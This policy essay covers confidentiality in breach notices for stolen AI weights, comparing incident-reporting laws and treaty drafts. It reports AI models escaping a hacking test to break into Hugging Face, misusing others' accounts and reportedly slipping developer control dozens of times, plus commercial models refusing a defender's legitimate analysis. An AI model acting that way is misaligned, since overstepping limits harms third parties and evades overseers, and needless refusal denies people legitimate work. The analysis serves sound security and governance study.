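A rival intelligence service may gain more from learning how a state detected a theft than from learning how the thief got in. Suppose, using invented figures, that its hackers already have five ways into a laboratory, and the laboratory would notice 70% of their attempts in time to stop them. A notice describing a sixth way in would give them one more option until the laboratory fixed the flaw. A notice explaining how the laboratory detects intruders might let them cut the chance of being noticed to 20%, whichever way in they chose. Their chance of success would then rise from 30% to 80% until the laboratory changed its detection method. This advantage is plausible for any attacker who is better at getting in than at staying hidden.

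The original thief already knows the method, so it gains even more from details about the alarm. A criminal gang with no way into the laboratory would gain more from learning the method. A government therefore has to consider who is likely to read the notice, and a notice that circulates among states will mostly reach readers with capable hackers of their own.

If a notice leaves out how the state detected the theft, other governments may not believe it. If the victim asks a foreign government to seize a server, that government will want to know how the victim can be sure the weights are there. Coe and Vaynman point out a similar dilemma in arms control, where publishing proof that a state has cheated can make it harder to catch the next violation.

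An international body could examine the evidence in private and vouch for it, but Iran's dispute with the IAEA suggests that some governments would not trust it to keep secrets or to reach a sound conclusion. To reduce the risk of leaks, the body could follow the rule for sensitive plant designs in Iran's safeguards agreement. Its experts would read the records at the laboratory and take away only their conclusion about what the thief copied.

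Technology might eventually reduce the need to show the records to anyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that both sides would vet and that could check how a data centre uses its AI chips without exposing models, data or code. Many of the technologies it discusses do not exist yet or have not been thoroughly tested, and they are meant to monitor compliance with rules on AI rather than to investigate thefts. When the evidence is an intercepted message, the intelligence service that obtained it may decide that letting even a few experts read it in private is too risky. The victim would then have to ask other governments to accept its claim without independent confirmation.

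## AI incident reports in 2026: the Hugging Face breach and the secrecy rules of AI laws

No government appears to have publicly sent another a breach notice about stolen AI weights. The closest examples from AI are notices about other kinds of incident, including two important ones from 2026. In July, Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI then announced that its models had caused it during an internal test. In September, three US agencies accused Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models through the models' public interfaces.

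Nobody stole weights in either case, but the notices show how much companies and governments are willing to reveal about an AI security incident. A government's notice also depends on what companies must tell that government. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would not require a company to report most thefts of weights.

### Six weeks of disclosures

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face did not know which model ran the system. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. It had informed law enforcement and was working with outside investigators.

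Five days later OpenAI (2026) reported that several of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face while it was testing how well they could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI called its findings preliminary and said it was sharing them early to help defenders understand what had happened and to show what models could now do.

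| Date in 2026 | Publisher | Main additions | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The intrusion, what the intruder reached, and the general route in | Who was responsible; exact dates |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible; the purpose of the test | The name of an outside product with an unfixed flaw; when OpenAI found out |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | A detailed technical timeline, dating the attack to 9–13 July | The name of the same product |
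| 28 July | OpenAI | The product's name; the models' use of accounts on four other services | The names of those services; when OpenAI found out |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A full technical report, with the dates of detection | Details of other incidents, according to California's later lawsuit |

In its July statement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say when. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, a security alert on 19 July led the company to discover what its models were doing, and it connected this with the Hugging Face incident the next day. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days, and Hugging Face had announced it three days before the alert. OpenAI also acknowledged in August that an internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May.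 The managers who handled a related security incident in early July had not understood how significant this was.

The order of events supports notifying more than a few trusted recipients. On 16 July Hugging Face could not have privately warned OpenAI about OpenAI's own models, because it did not know they were involved. OpenAI's account does not say that the public notice helped its staff make the connection, but it is hard to see how they could have made it so quickly without one. A state whose weights have been stolen may likewise not know which foreign company is unwittingly hosting the copy.

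### Details that waited for a repair

Hugging Face described the general route into its systems in the same post that announced it had closed it. OpenAI could not do this on 21 July because one of the flaws was in another company's product and the maker was still working on a fix. OpenAI told the maker about the flaw and publicly described the product only by its type. A week later it named the product, Artifactory. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the maker, JFrog, had confirmed a fix.

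This is roughly the order that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act aims for, with the manufacturer learning the details first. The drawback is that, unless JFrog warned them privately, other companies using Artifactory spent a week not knowing that AI models had broken through it. Attackers, meanwhile, had a hint, because a skilled reader could have drawn up a fairly short list of products of that type.

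Hugging Face's long report of 27 July also left the product unnamed, and OpenAI named it the next day. OpenAI had contributed to that report, so the two companies may have agreed on the order of publication. Two governments investigating the same theft might not coordinate as well. If the laboratory's country withholds the name of a vulnerable product but the country where the stolen files turned up publishes it, the first country's caution achieves nothing.

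In its 28 July update, OpenAI also left out the names of the four services on which its models had used other people's accounts, and promised to notify the owners directly. Reuters nevertheless reported that the models had gained access to systems at Modal Labs, a cloud company, and Modal confirmed it. Hugging Face then amended its own report to clarify that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure, and that the opening was in something one of Modal's customers was running. A breach notice that names a cloud company too early could similarly damage a business that did nothing wrong.

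Hugging Face was more open about its defences. It revealed that an AI system sorts its security alerts, and that it had since arranged for serious alerts to reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. Because the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend, a reader might infer that weekend cover had been weaker before. Knowing this could have helped an attacker, but Hugging Face published the information only after making the change.

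The company also disclosed that commercial AI models had refused to help it analyse the attack because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. An attacker could learn from this that a victim without such a model may lose time. Hugging Face shared the information so that other defenders would have one ready, and the defenders who needed this advice far outnumber the attackers.

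### The questions outsiders asked

By 24 July OpenAI was under public pressure to release more information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the incident. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works for a competitor, asked for a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posted a list of 13 points to explore, including whether the models had colluded.

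*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) collects many of the open questions. Some are about how worrying the behaviour was: what instructions and incentives the models had, and how they differed from the public versions. Others are about OpenAI's conduct and plans, such as whether it had seen similar incidents before, how quickly it alerted those affected, and when and with what safeguards it would resume testing.

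A company could answer many of these questions without helping an attacker. The date it warned Hugging Face, for example, gives away no technique. But Arnold and Llerena also ask how OpenAI detected the breach, what features its isolated test environment had and which security measures it planned to add. In a breach notice, those answers would be defence detail. An outsider also needs them to judge whether the company was careless, so withholding them protects a negligent company as well as a careful one.

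OpenAI answered several of the questions in August. It also had two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own report. This is a reasonable way to handle sensitive evidence, because an outside team can examine more than the public sees, and readers do not have to rely only on the company's judgement of itself.

Arnold and Llerena argue that the public discussion improved understanding of the incident. Most of the experts who analysed it work outside government, and some of the questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. A confidential report to one agency would not have reached these people. Arnold and Llerena accept that concerns about hazardous information and company secrets are real, but still want such discussions held in public where possible.

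Their evidence that the questions were good is persuasive, but it is weaker on whether public pressure produced the answers, because OpenAI had already promised on 21 July to release more when its investigation finished. The incident was also unusually safe to discuss because OpenAI could stop its own models, and it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased one. After a theft of weights, the thief would be reading the public discussion too, and experts' speculation about how investigators traced the copy might show the thief what to change.

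### What California's investigators received

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The complaint is partly about disclosure. It alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

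Bonta's office had sent OpenAI subpoenas (legal demands for evidence). It says the company replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which contained "high-level descriptions of select security incidents". The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation.

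OpenAI responded that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, notified the affected organisations and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. It also said that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and press reports do not explain why OpenAI redacted the messages. It may have had good reasons, such as protecting a customer or keeping an unfixed flaw secret.

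Even so, details that should be kept from the public can sometimes be given to an investigator, who can be required to keep them secret. If Bonta's account is accurate, a government with subpoena powers spent months trying to get details of AI security incidents and received mostly summaries. A foreign government relying on that government for a breach notice would have received even less.

Other states have also pressed for information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand by several attorneys general. It described OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI had been testing it internally and says it never intended to release it. A similar mistake in a breach notice could lead other governments to search for a product that never existed.

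### The September advisory on copied capabilities

The US advisory of 8 September 2026 concerned distillation, training one AI model on the answers of another. A company can use it to copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

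The agencies gave specific details. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that they listed the American models each company had allegedly used, including 18 for Moonshot AI. They also said the companies disguised their requests by spreading them over many accounts and sending them through intermediaries that removed identifying information. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that when a provider blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another.

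The advisory matched these tactics to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and described several not yet in it, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, circulated the advisory under TLP:CLEAR, the label for information that anyone may read. The agencies had already published it publicly online.

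The advisory was meant "to raise awareness" of the campaigns against leading US AI companies, according to CISA's release, published in Manufacturing Business Technology as *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. Its practical advice was mainly for companies that provide AI models. The agencies also called for better information sharing among the US government, industry and allied nations.

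Publishing this much about the method probably did little harm. The accused companies already knew their own methods, and other would-be copiers could have bought the same proxy services. Publication could also help defenders. Distillation takes a great many requests over weeks or months, so a provider that learns the signs has a chance to stop it partway, whereas a thief who copies the weights needs to succeed only once. The advisory is therefore good evidence that governments will publish details of a method when defenders can use them quickly, but poor evidence that they would do so after a theft of weights through an unfixed flaw.

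The list of models may have revealed more about American defences than the description of tactics did. Moonshot AI can compare the 18 models with its own records. If it used 25, for example, it now knows seven of its campaigns may have gone unnoticed, and can study what they had in common. The agencies presumably decided a credible public accusation was worth this risk.

They also suggested that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers without telling them. Publishing the idea could discourage distillation, because a company that suspects some of its training data is faulty has to check all of it. As with fake weight files, the sensitive information is which answers are false. The Next Web pointed out that if a provider suspects the wrong customer, an innocent user would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

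The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

### Theft that nobody has to report

The agencies could publish what they had found out for themselves. A government that depends on a company's report needs a law that requires one. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena note that all three define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

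- Someone gains access to a model's weights, modifies them or copies them out without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold for such a risk is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

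The first kind most obviously applies to stolen weights, but its last condition excludes most thefts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* covers exfiltration of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would have nothing to report under this part of the definition. The duty might begin months later, if someone used the copy in an attack that injured a hospital patient and investigators connected the attack to the theft.

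A lawyer might argue that the theft fits the second kind because the weights were worth more than $1 billion and losing them was enough damage to qualify. This argument would probably fail, because the laws define catastrophic risk by what a model does, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. When a person steals a model's weights, the model has not yet done any such thing. The fourth kind could cover a model that tricked its developer so that it could copy out its own weights, but not theft by a burglar or a bribed employee.

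Even the Hugging Face breach may not have qualified. Arnold and Llerena checked it against each condition for the fourth kind of incident. The models arguably deceived OpenAI, though they may simply have used every means available to complete their task. The condition about the test's purpose was arguably met, because the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to satisfy was materially increased catastrophic risk, since nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited. Arnold and Llerena object that a company can often settle such questions only by investigating, while the point of a report is to bring out that information.

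New York's legislature passed a broader rule in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act would have required companies to report the theft of weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not yet happened. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. This made compliance simpler for companies working in both states, but it removed the reporting duty that would have been most useful for a breach notice.

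Arnold and Llerena want legislators to require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. The burden would be modest, since thefts of advanced models should be rare and a first report can be short.

### What the state reports contain and who may read them

When an incident does qualify, a California developer must report its date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was connected with the developer's internal use of a model. The developer need not say how an intruder got in or how it detected the intrusion. This helps confidentiality, because an agency cannot leak details it never received. But the report is seriously limited as a breach notice, because the developer is not specifically required to say how complete a stolen copy is or what the model can do.

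California requires reports to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life, as Brookings and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explain. Illinois requires reports to its emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. New York also has a 72-hour deadline, and its reports go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Only California's law was in force during the Hugging Face breach, as the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

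California's officials may pass an incident report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. A provision reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack requires them to first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but leaves the decision to them. It resembles Article 6(2) of the nuclear convention, but covers what the recipient passes on instead of what the victim discloses.

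The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law. Illinois also exempts certain information from its freedom of information law, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. But state exemptions do not bind the federal government. Once California has sent a report to a federal agency, a journalist can request it from that agency under federal law. The report would probably stay confidential, because federal law has its own exceptions for trade secrets and classified information.

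From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also publish a combined, anonymised summary of incidents each year. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because the state has only a handful of advanced developers, anonymity may do little to hide which one was affected. If a summary mentioned one theft of weights in a year, journalists would try to identify the developer and might well succeed.

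California has a stronger rule for the safety documents that developers publish. A developer may black out passages to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years. Unlike governments that receive a warning under the nuclear convention, readers of these documents know that information was removed, and an investigator can later ask to see it.

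### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU requires companies to report much more. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The act defines a serious incident by its results, including death, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether a theft with no visible consequences meets this definition.

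The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is much clearer. It lists the exfiltration of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach and allows five days for a first report. Companies can choose to sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused.

The first report under the code should cover the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and what the company recommends the authorities do. Further reports follow at least every four weeks until the incident is over, and a final one is due within 60 days after that. By then the company should also have analysed the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The EU can therefore receive details of both methods and defences,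 whereas California may receive only a paragraph.

Article 78 protects this information by requiring the authorities to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets, investigations, classified information and matters of public and national security. They may request only the information they strictly need, and they must secure it against hackers and delete it when they no longer need it. When companies publish summaries of their safety documents under the code, they can remove details that would undermine their security measures or reveal sensitive commercial information.

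The Hugging Face breach showed that incident reporting under the EU AI Act can work, since OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office as well as to the public (Herbosch, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the incident was reportable under the act but that future ones may not be. One likely gap is models that a company never sells, because the act's duties mainly apply to models on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available by the end of July, but OpenAI never intended to release the other model it named. If a thief stole only an unreleased prototype from a laboratory in California, the developer could argue that the EU had no right to a report.

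The act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European defence ministry would not have to tell the AI Office if its own model were stolen. The nuclear convention has a similar gap for weapons programmes.

| Law | Is theft of weights reportable? | What the report contains | Who receives it | May it go abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, link to internal use | Office of Emergency Services, which may inform the federal government and state bodies | No direct route to foreign governments |
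| New York RAISE Act | Same definition | Little more than a date and a short summary | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Apparently no direct route |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same definition | Little more than a date and a short summary | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Apparently no direct route |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes under the code; doubtful under the act alone if no harm follows | Chain of events, model, harm and response; later the root cause | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |

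### Article 78(5) and sharing with other countries

Article 78(5) is the only provision in these four laws that clearly allows for confidential reports going to other countries. It lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary and in line with international and trade agreements. The regulators' countries must have concluded confidentiality arrangements that guarantee an adequate level of protection.

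The clause is useful only to governments that have made suitable arrangements in advance. Suppose a thief steals weights from a laboratory in Paris, and investigators suspect the files are on a server in Japan. The Commission has the company's report and can send the Japanese regulator whatever the regulator needs, provided the EU already has a suitable arrangement with Japan. Otherwise, someone would first have to negotiate one, which could take months, while the thief might move the files within hours.

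Article 78(5) also does not require the Commission to get consent from the company or from the member state where the theft took place, although an arrangement with another country could require either. This makes sharing information faster than under the amended nuclear convention, which has a consent rule. It may also make companies more careful about what they write in their reports.

The clause covers only "regulatory authorities", and the organisation best able to help may not be one. Arnold and Llerena recommend the UK's AI Security Institute as a source of expertise, but the institute tests models and does not regulate companies. A police force that could seize the server might not qualify either. The arrangement with each country would need to let its regulator pass the information to such bodies.

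Officials do not need Article 78(5) to share facts that are not confidential. If the company has already announced the theft, the Commission can tell any government about it. Another paragraph of Article 78 preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to circulate warnings, including across borders. But a company may well regard the theft itself as a business secret until it has told its investors and customers. A cautious official might then wait for a confidentiality arrangement before sending even a one-line warning.

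### Information that state agencies cannot pass on

Some US state laws restrict the sharing of what agencies learn from companies' assessments of their own internal AI use. Arnold and Llerena call these restrictions confusing. Such an assessment might reveal surprising progress in AI research or worrying deception by an unreleased model. National security is mostly a federal matter, and they argue that this information is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

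Under California's law, for example, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of these assessments, which cover catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Sidley Austin's copy of the bill. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The law allows officials to pass on incident reports and whistleblower reports, but does not list the summaries among the documents they may share.

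There are good reasons for the restriction. Companies may write more frankly if they know only a few people will read the result. A thief who read an assessment of an unreleased model would also learn whether the model was worth stealing.

But after a theft, other governments would urgently need to know what the stolen model could do. If the developer had never released the model, the summary might be one of the few descriptions of its capabilities outside the company, and the restriction could keep that description out of a breach notice. A better rule would normally keep the summaries confidential but let officials send them to the federal government after a theft.

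### How domestic law limits a breach notice

A government can notify others only of what it knows and may lawfully share. If a thief copied an unreleased model from a laboratory in San Francisco and nobody was hurt, California's incident law would not require a report. The EU might not receive one either. The federal government would learn of the theft only if the developer reported it voluntarily or an agency discovered it independently, so even if a treaty required the United States to send breach notices, it might not know there was a theft to report.

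The developer would have reason to report the theft voluntarily, because it would want the FBI's help in finding the thief. Hugging Face similarly reported its intrusion to law enforcement within days. SB 53's limits on sharing would not apply to information that the FBI gathered in its own investigation, and the Convention on Cybercrime already allows parties to share such information on confidential terms. For now, a police investigation is probably a better source for an American breach notice than any of the three state laws.

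If a treaty on stolen weights copied the nuclear convention's exception for national law, a government could also use the confidentiality rules already in its AI laws as an excuse to send a nearly empty notice. A country joining such a treaty would therefore first need to change its law to require developers to report thefts before anyone is hurt and to allow officials to send the necessary parts of those reports abroad.

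## A confidentiality clause and a staged notice for stolen AI weights

States have not agreed on what belongs in a breach notice. The closest texts are a draft treaty on superintelligence, which researchers published in November 2025, and a declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris a year later, but neither has a full set of confidentiality rules. States could adapt the full set in the Chemical Weapons Convention for stolen weights.

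### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train models, and a new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate compliance checks. No government has adopted the draft, and its drafters acknowledge that the checks could leak sensitive information.

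Article X requires the body's information division to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. This is a little weaker than the IAEA's duty to take "every precaution", which the commentary cites as a precedent. The division must also maintain confidential reporting channels, which people may use anonymously. The commentary suggests borrowing originator control from intelligence agencies, but the articles do not include it.

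The draft gives more protection to whistleblowers than to states. Anyone who reveals a whistleblower's identity without authorisation violates the agreement, and the coalition's Executive Council can respond with measures such as calling for sanctions. The draft sets no specific penalty for leaking a state's secrets, including those in a report of a theft.

The limits on inspectors would suit investigating a theft quite well. Both the inspected state and the state that asked for a surprise inspection must approve the inspectors, who may report only what is relevant to the agreement. Inspectors at a training site may not remove data or storage devices. At sites that matter for national security, the body can rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

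Other provisions would make the body a risky place to send a breach notice. It can demand checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, including the final version. It would then hold weights that are themselves worth stealing, protected by "robust security practices" that the draft does not define. It must also give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. If a British laboratory's weights were stolen and Britain suspected one of those two countries, the body would have to pass Britain's report to the suspect. Scher and colleagues include this rule because they expect both powers to insist on checking compliance themselves. That is a good reason to share inspection results, but not the details of an unfixed flaw.

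*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated text from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a 2025 book on the same danger, has a more cautious rule. Its agency keeps information about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation, and then gives all parties enough information to judge for themselves. Like WHO's release trigger, this one depends on a finding by the international body. Both drafts also let the agency's head share detailed information with states or the public if doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Neither draft requires the head to consult the affected state first, which WHO must do.

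Neither draft specifically requires a state to report stolen weights. The reporting duties concern training runs and AI chips, so a thief who ran a stolen model without training it further would not exceed the training limits. Scher and colleagues suggest useful preparations, including hotlines between American and Chinese officials and yearly confidential disclosures of what each country's most consequential AI systems can do. If the two governments had exchanged these disclosures, a first warning could simply refer to one.

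### What the Paris Call promises

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a political declaration, not a treaty. The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) stresses the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" in areas that include incident reporting. The commitment itself is much vaguer. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories consider rapid alert systems essential, "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents, and see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration does not mention the theft of weights, but such a theft would presumably count as a serious cyber incident.

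The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments on the day of signing: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also listed ten companies, and the declaration was still open to new endorsements. By the next day the Dutch government's list included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer included one company, Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, though the US Treasury Secretary took part in the talks. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the most likely victims of a theft, signed and so endorsed shared alerts, but the US government, which would have to send the notice, has not endorsed them.

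The declaration does not protect the contents of incident reports, although it promises whistleblowers confidential channels and limits the publication of test results to "non-sensitive findings". Since the signatories want to build on existing cybersecurity arrangements, they would probably use the TLP labels for these reports.

### Anonymous and tiered reports

Gekker and colleagues are more specific, though their ideas are mainly for companies and their own governments. They propose a dedicated centre for AI security information, like those in finance and energy. Companies could remove names from reports, combine several incidents into one or restrict details to certain tiers of members. The government would receive a version without confidential details of the models. Gekker and colleagues want the centre to put speed and usefulness before completeness, and to treat its own computers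 as a valuable target.

Anonymity works better for a warning about how a theft happened than for one about what was stolen. A laboratory could warn others about a flaw in shared equipment without giving its name, and the others could protect themselves just as well. But a warning about a stolen model has to name the model, which identifies the developer. If both warnings arrive on the same day, readers will connect them. Combining reports provides only limited anonymity, as with California's yearly summaries, because there are so few advanced developers.

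Tiers are more useful because recipients differ in what they can do with the information. Deciding who belongs in each tier is difficult, particularly when the members are states and one of them may have stolen the weights.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, visit chemical plants and military sites, where they may learn valuable secrets. The convention's Confidentiality Annex governs how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) handles this information. Scher and colleagues borrow the convention's surprise inspections and parts of its dispute procedure, but not this annex. They leave many details to future annexes, so a similar confidentiality annex would be easy to add.

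Information is confidential if it came from the state it concerns and that state designates it confidential. The OPCW's Director-General can also treat information as confidential if a leak could reasonably be expected to harm the state it concerns or the working of the convention. The annex requires a classification system, and the OPCW uses three grades based on how much damage a leak would do: Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. Unlike a TLP label, the grade determines how staff store and handle a document.

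OPCW staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work, and the OPCW may ask states only for the minimum it requires. Where possible, it stores data in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Photographs and plans needed only to inspect one site can stay locked at that site. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. States that receive information must protect it according to its confidentiality grade and, on request, explain how they handle it. The nuclear convention does not require states to explain this, so a sender may learn about a recipient's poor security only after a leak.

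The OPCW's Director-General must promptly investigate if a member state alleges a leak, so an accusation like Iran's against the IAEA would start an inquiry automatically. The Director-General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission considers disputes between a state and the organisation. But states have to help only "to the extent possible", and the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. The procedure could deter a careless employee, but probably not a government that passes a notice to its own hackers.

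The annex also does not link the release of information to an event, such as the repair of a software flaw, though it does call for criteria on how long secrecy is justified. A clause on stolen weights would have to add that link.

### A possible clause

The following clause is a constructed example, not a text that any government has proposed:

1. A party with good reason to believe that someone has copied the weights of a covered model held in its territory shall notify all other parties within 24 hours.
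2. The notice shall give the fact of the loss, the model's name and its dangerous capabilities. The party may delay the notice by up to 72 hours while it or another party tries to stop the transfer.
3. The party may withhold other information if disclosure would help someone repeat the theft, or would reveal how the party protects, monitors or investigates its systems. It shall mark each omission and give the ground.
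4. The party shall release information that it withheld to prevent a repeat of the theft once an effective mitigation is available. After 90 days it shall release the information anyway, unless a reviewer allows more time.
5. Recipients shall use the information only to protect systems or to find and stop the copy. They shall obtain the originator's consent before sharing it beyond its label, and shall report any suspected leak within 24 hours.
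6. If another party asks, a reviewer sworn to secrecy shall check whether the omissions meet paragraph 3.

Several parts have precedents. The 24-hour deadline resembles the WHO's, and the mitigation trigger comes from the EU's vulnerability rules. The consent rule follows the amended nuclear convention, and the duty to report leaks follows German practice with TLP. The requirement to mark omissions follows California's rule for the safety documents that developers publish. The compulsory minimum, the reviewer, and the 72-hour and 90-day limits are new. Both limits are guesses, and negotiators would need evidence on how long police operations and repairs take.

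The clause omits the nuclear convention's exception for national law so that a government could not avoid sending a notice by declaring every theft a state secret. But some countries would have to change their secrecy laws before joining, and might decide not to join.

The parties would also need to define "covered model". A list of names would reveal unreleased models, so a threshold based on test results would be better. For example, any model that could break into well-defended networks without human help would qualify, even if outsiders didn't know it existed.

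### The first day

The running example of the remote-management controllers shows how the clause would work. State A's leading laboratory finds that someone used a flaw in these controllers to copy a model that is very good at hacking. Laboratories in several other countries use the same product, and its manufacturer needs ten days to write an update. The details, including the wording of the notices, are invented.

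State A sends separate documents, so that the strictest label doesn't end up governing everything. Every party receives this one:

> TLP:AMBER. State A has good reason to believe that someone has copied the weights of the model named below. In tests, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in common business software without human help. Assume that the copy is complete and usable. Bring forward software updates for hospitals, power companies and banks. Report suspected use of the model to the contact below at any hour. Under paragraph 3, State A has withheld the route, the flaw, the means of detection and its remaining defences.

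AMBER lets a national cybersecurity agency warn the hospitals and companies it serves. But a notice sent to more than a hundred governments will very likely leak, so State A has to write it as if the thief will read it. State A therefore tells recipients to assume the thief has a complete copy. If every notice includes this instruction unless the transfer clearly failed, the thief cannot tell from it what the victim's records show.

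National agencies with laboratories at risk, in countries that State A does not suspect, receive a second document:

> TLP:AMBER, for AI laboratories only. An intruder may be able to reach model weights through equipment for managing servers remotely. Disconnect this equipment from outside networks today. Keep all connection records. A full explanation will follow when an update is available.

The agencies mark the document AMBER+STRICT when they pass it on, so that each laboratory shares it only internally. State A leaves out its own name and the name of the stolen model, but readers who receive both documents on the same day will probably guess that they are connected.

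Only the manufacturer receives a full account of the flaw. If the manufacturer is in another country, State A uses the document to permit that country's agency to help with the repair.

### After the repair and after the investigation

On the tenth day the manufacturer releases its update. Keeping the flaw secret now protects much less, so State A sends a third document to all parties, including any that it suspects:

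> This notice is marked TLP:GREEN and is for security staff at AI laboratories and their suppliers. The annex names the product and affected versions and explains the flaw. Install the update before reconnecting the equipment. Search the past twelve months of records for the signs of intrusion listed in the annex.

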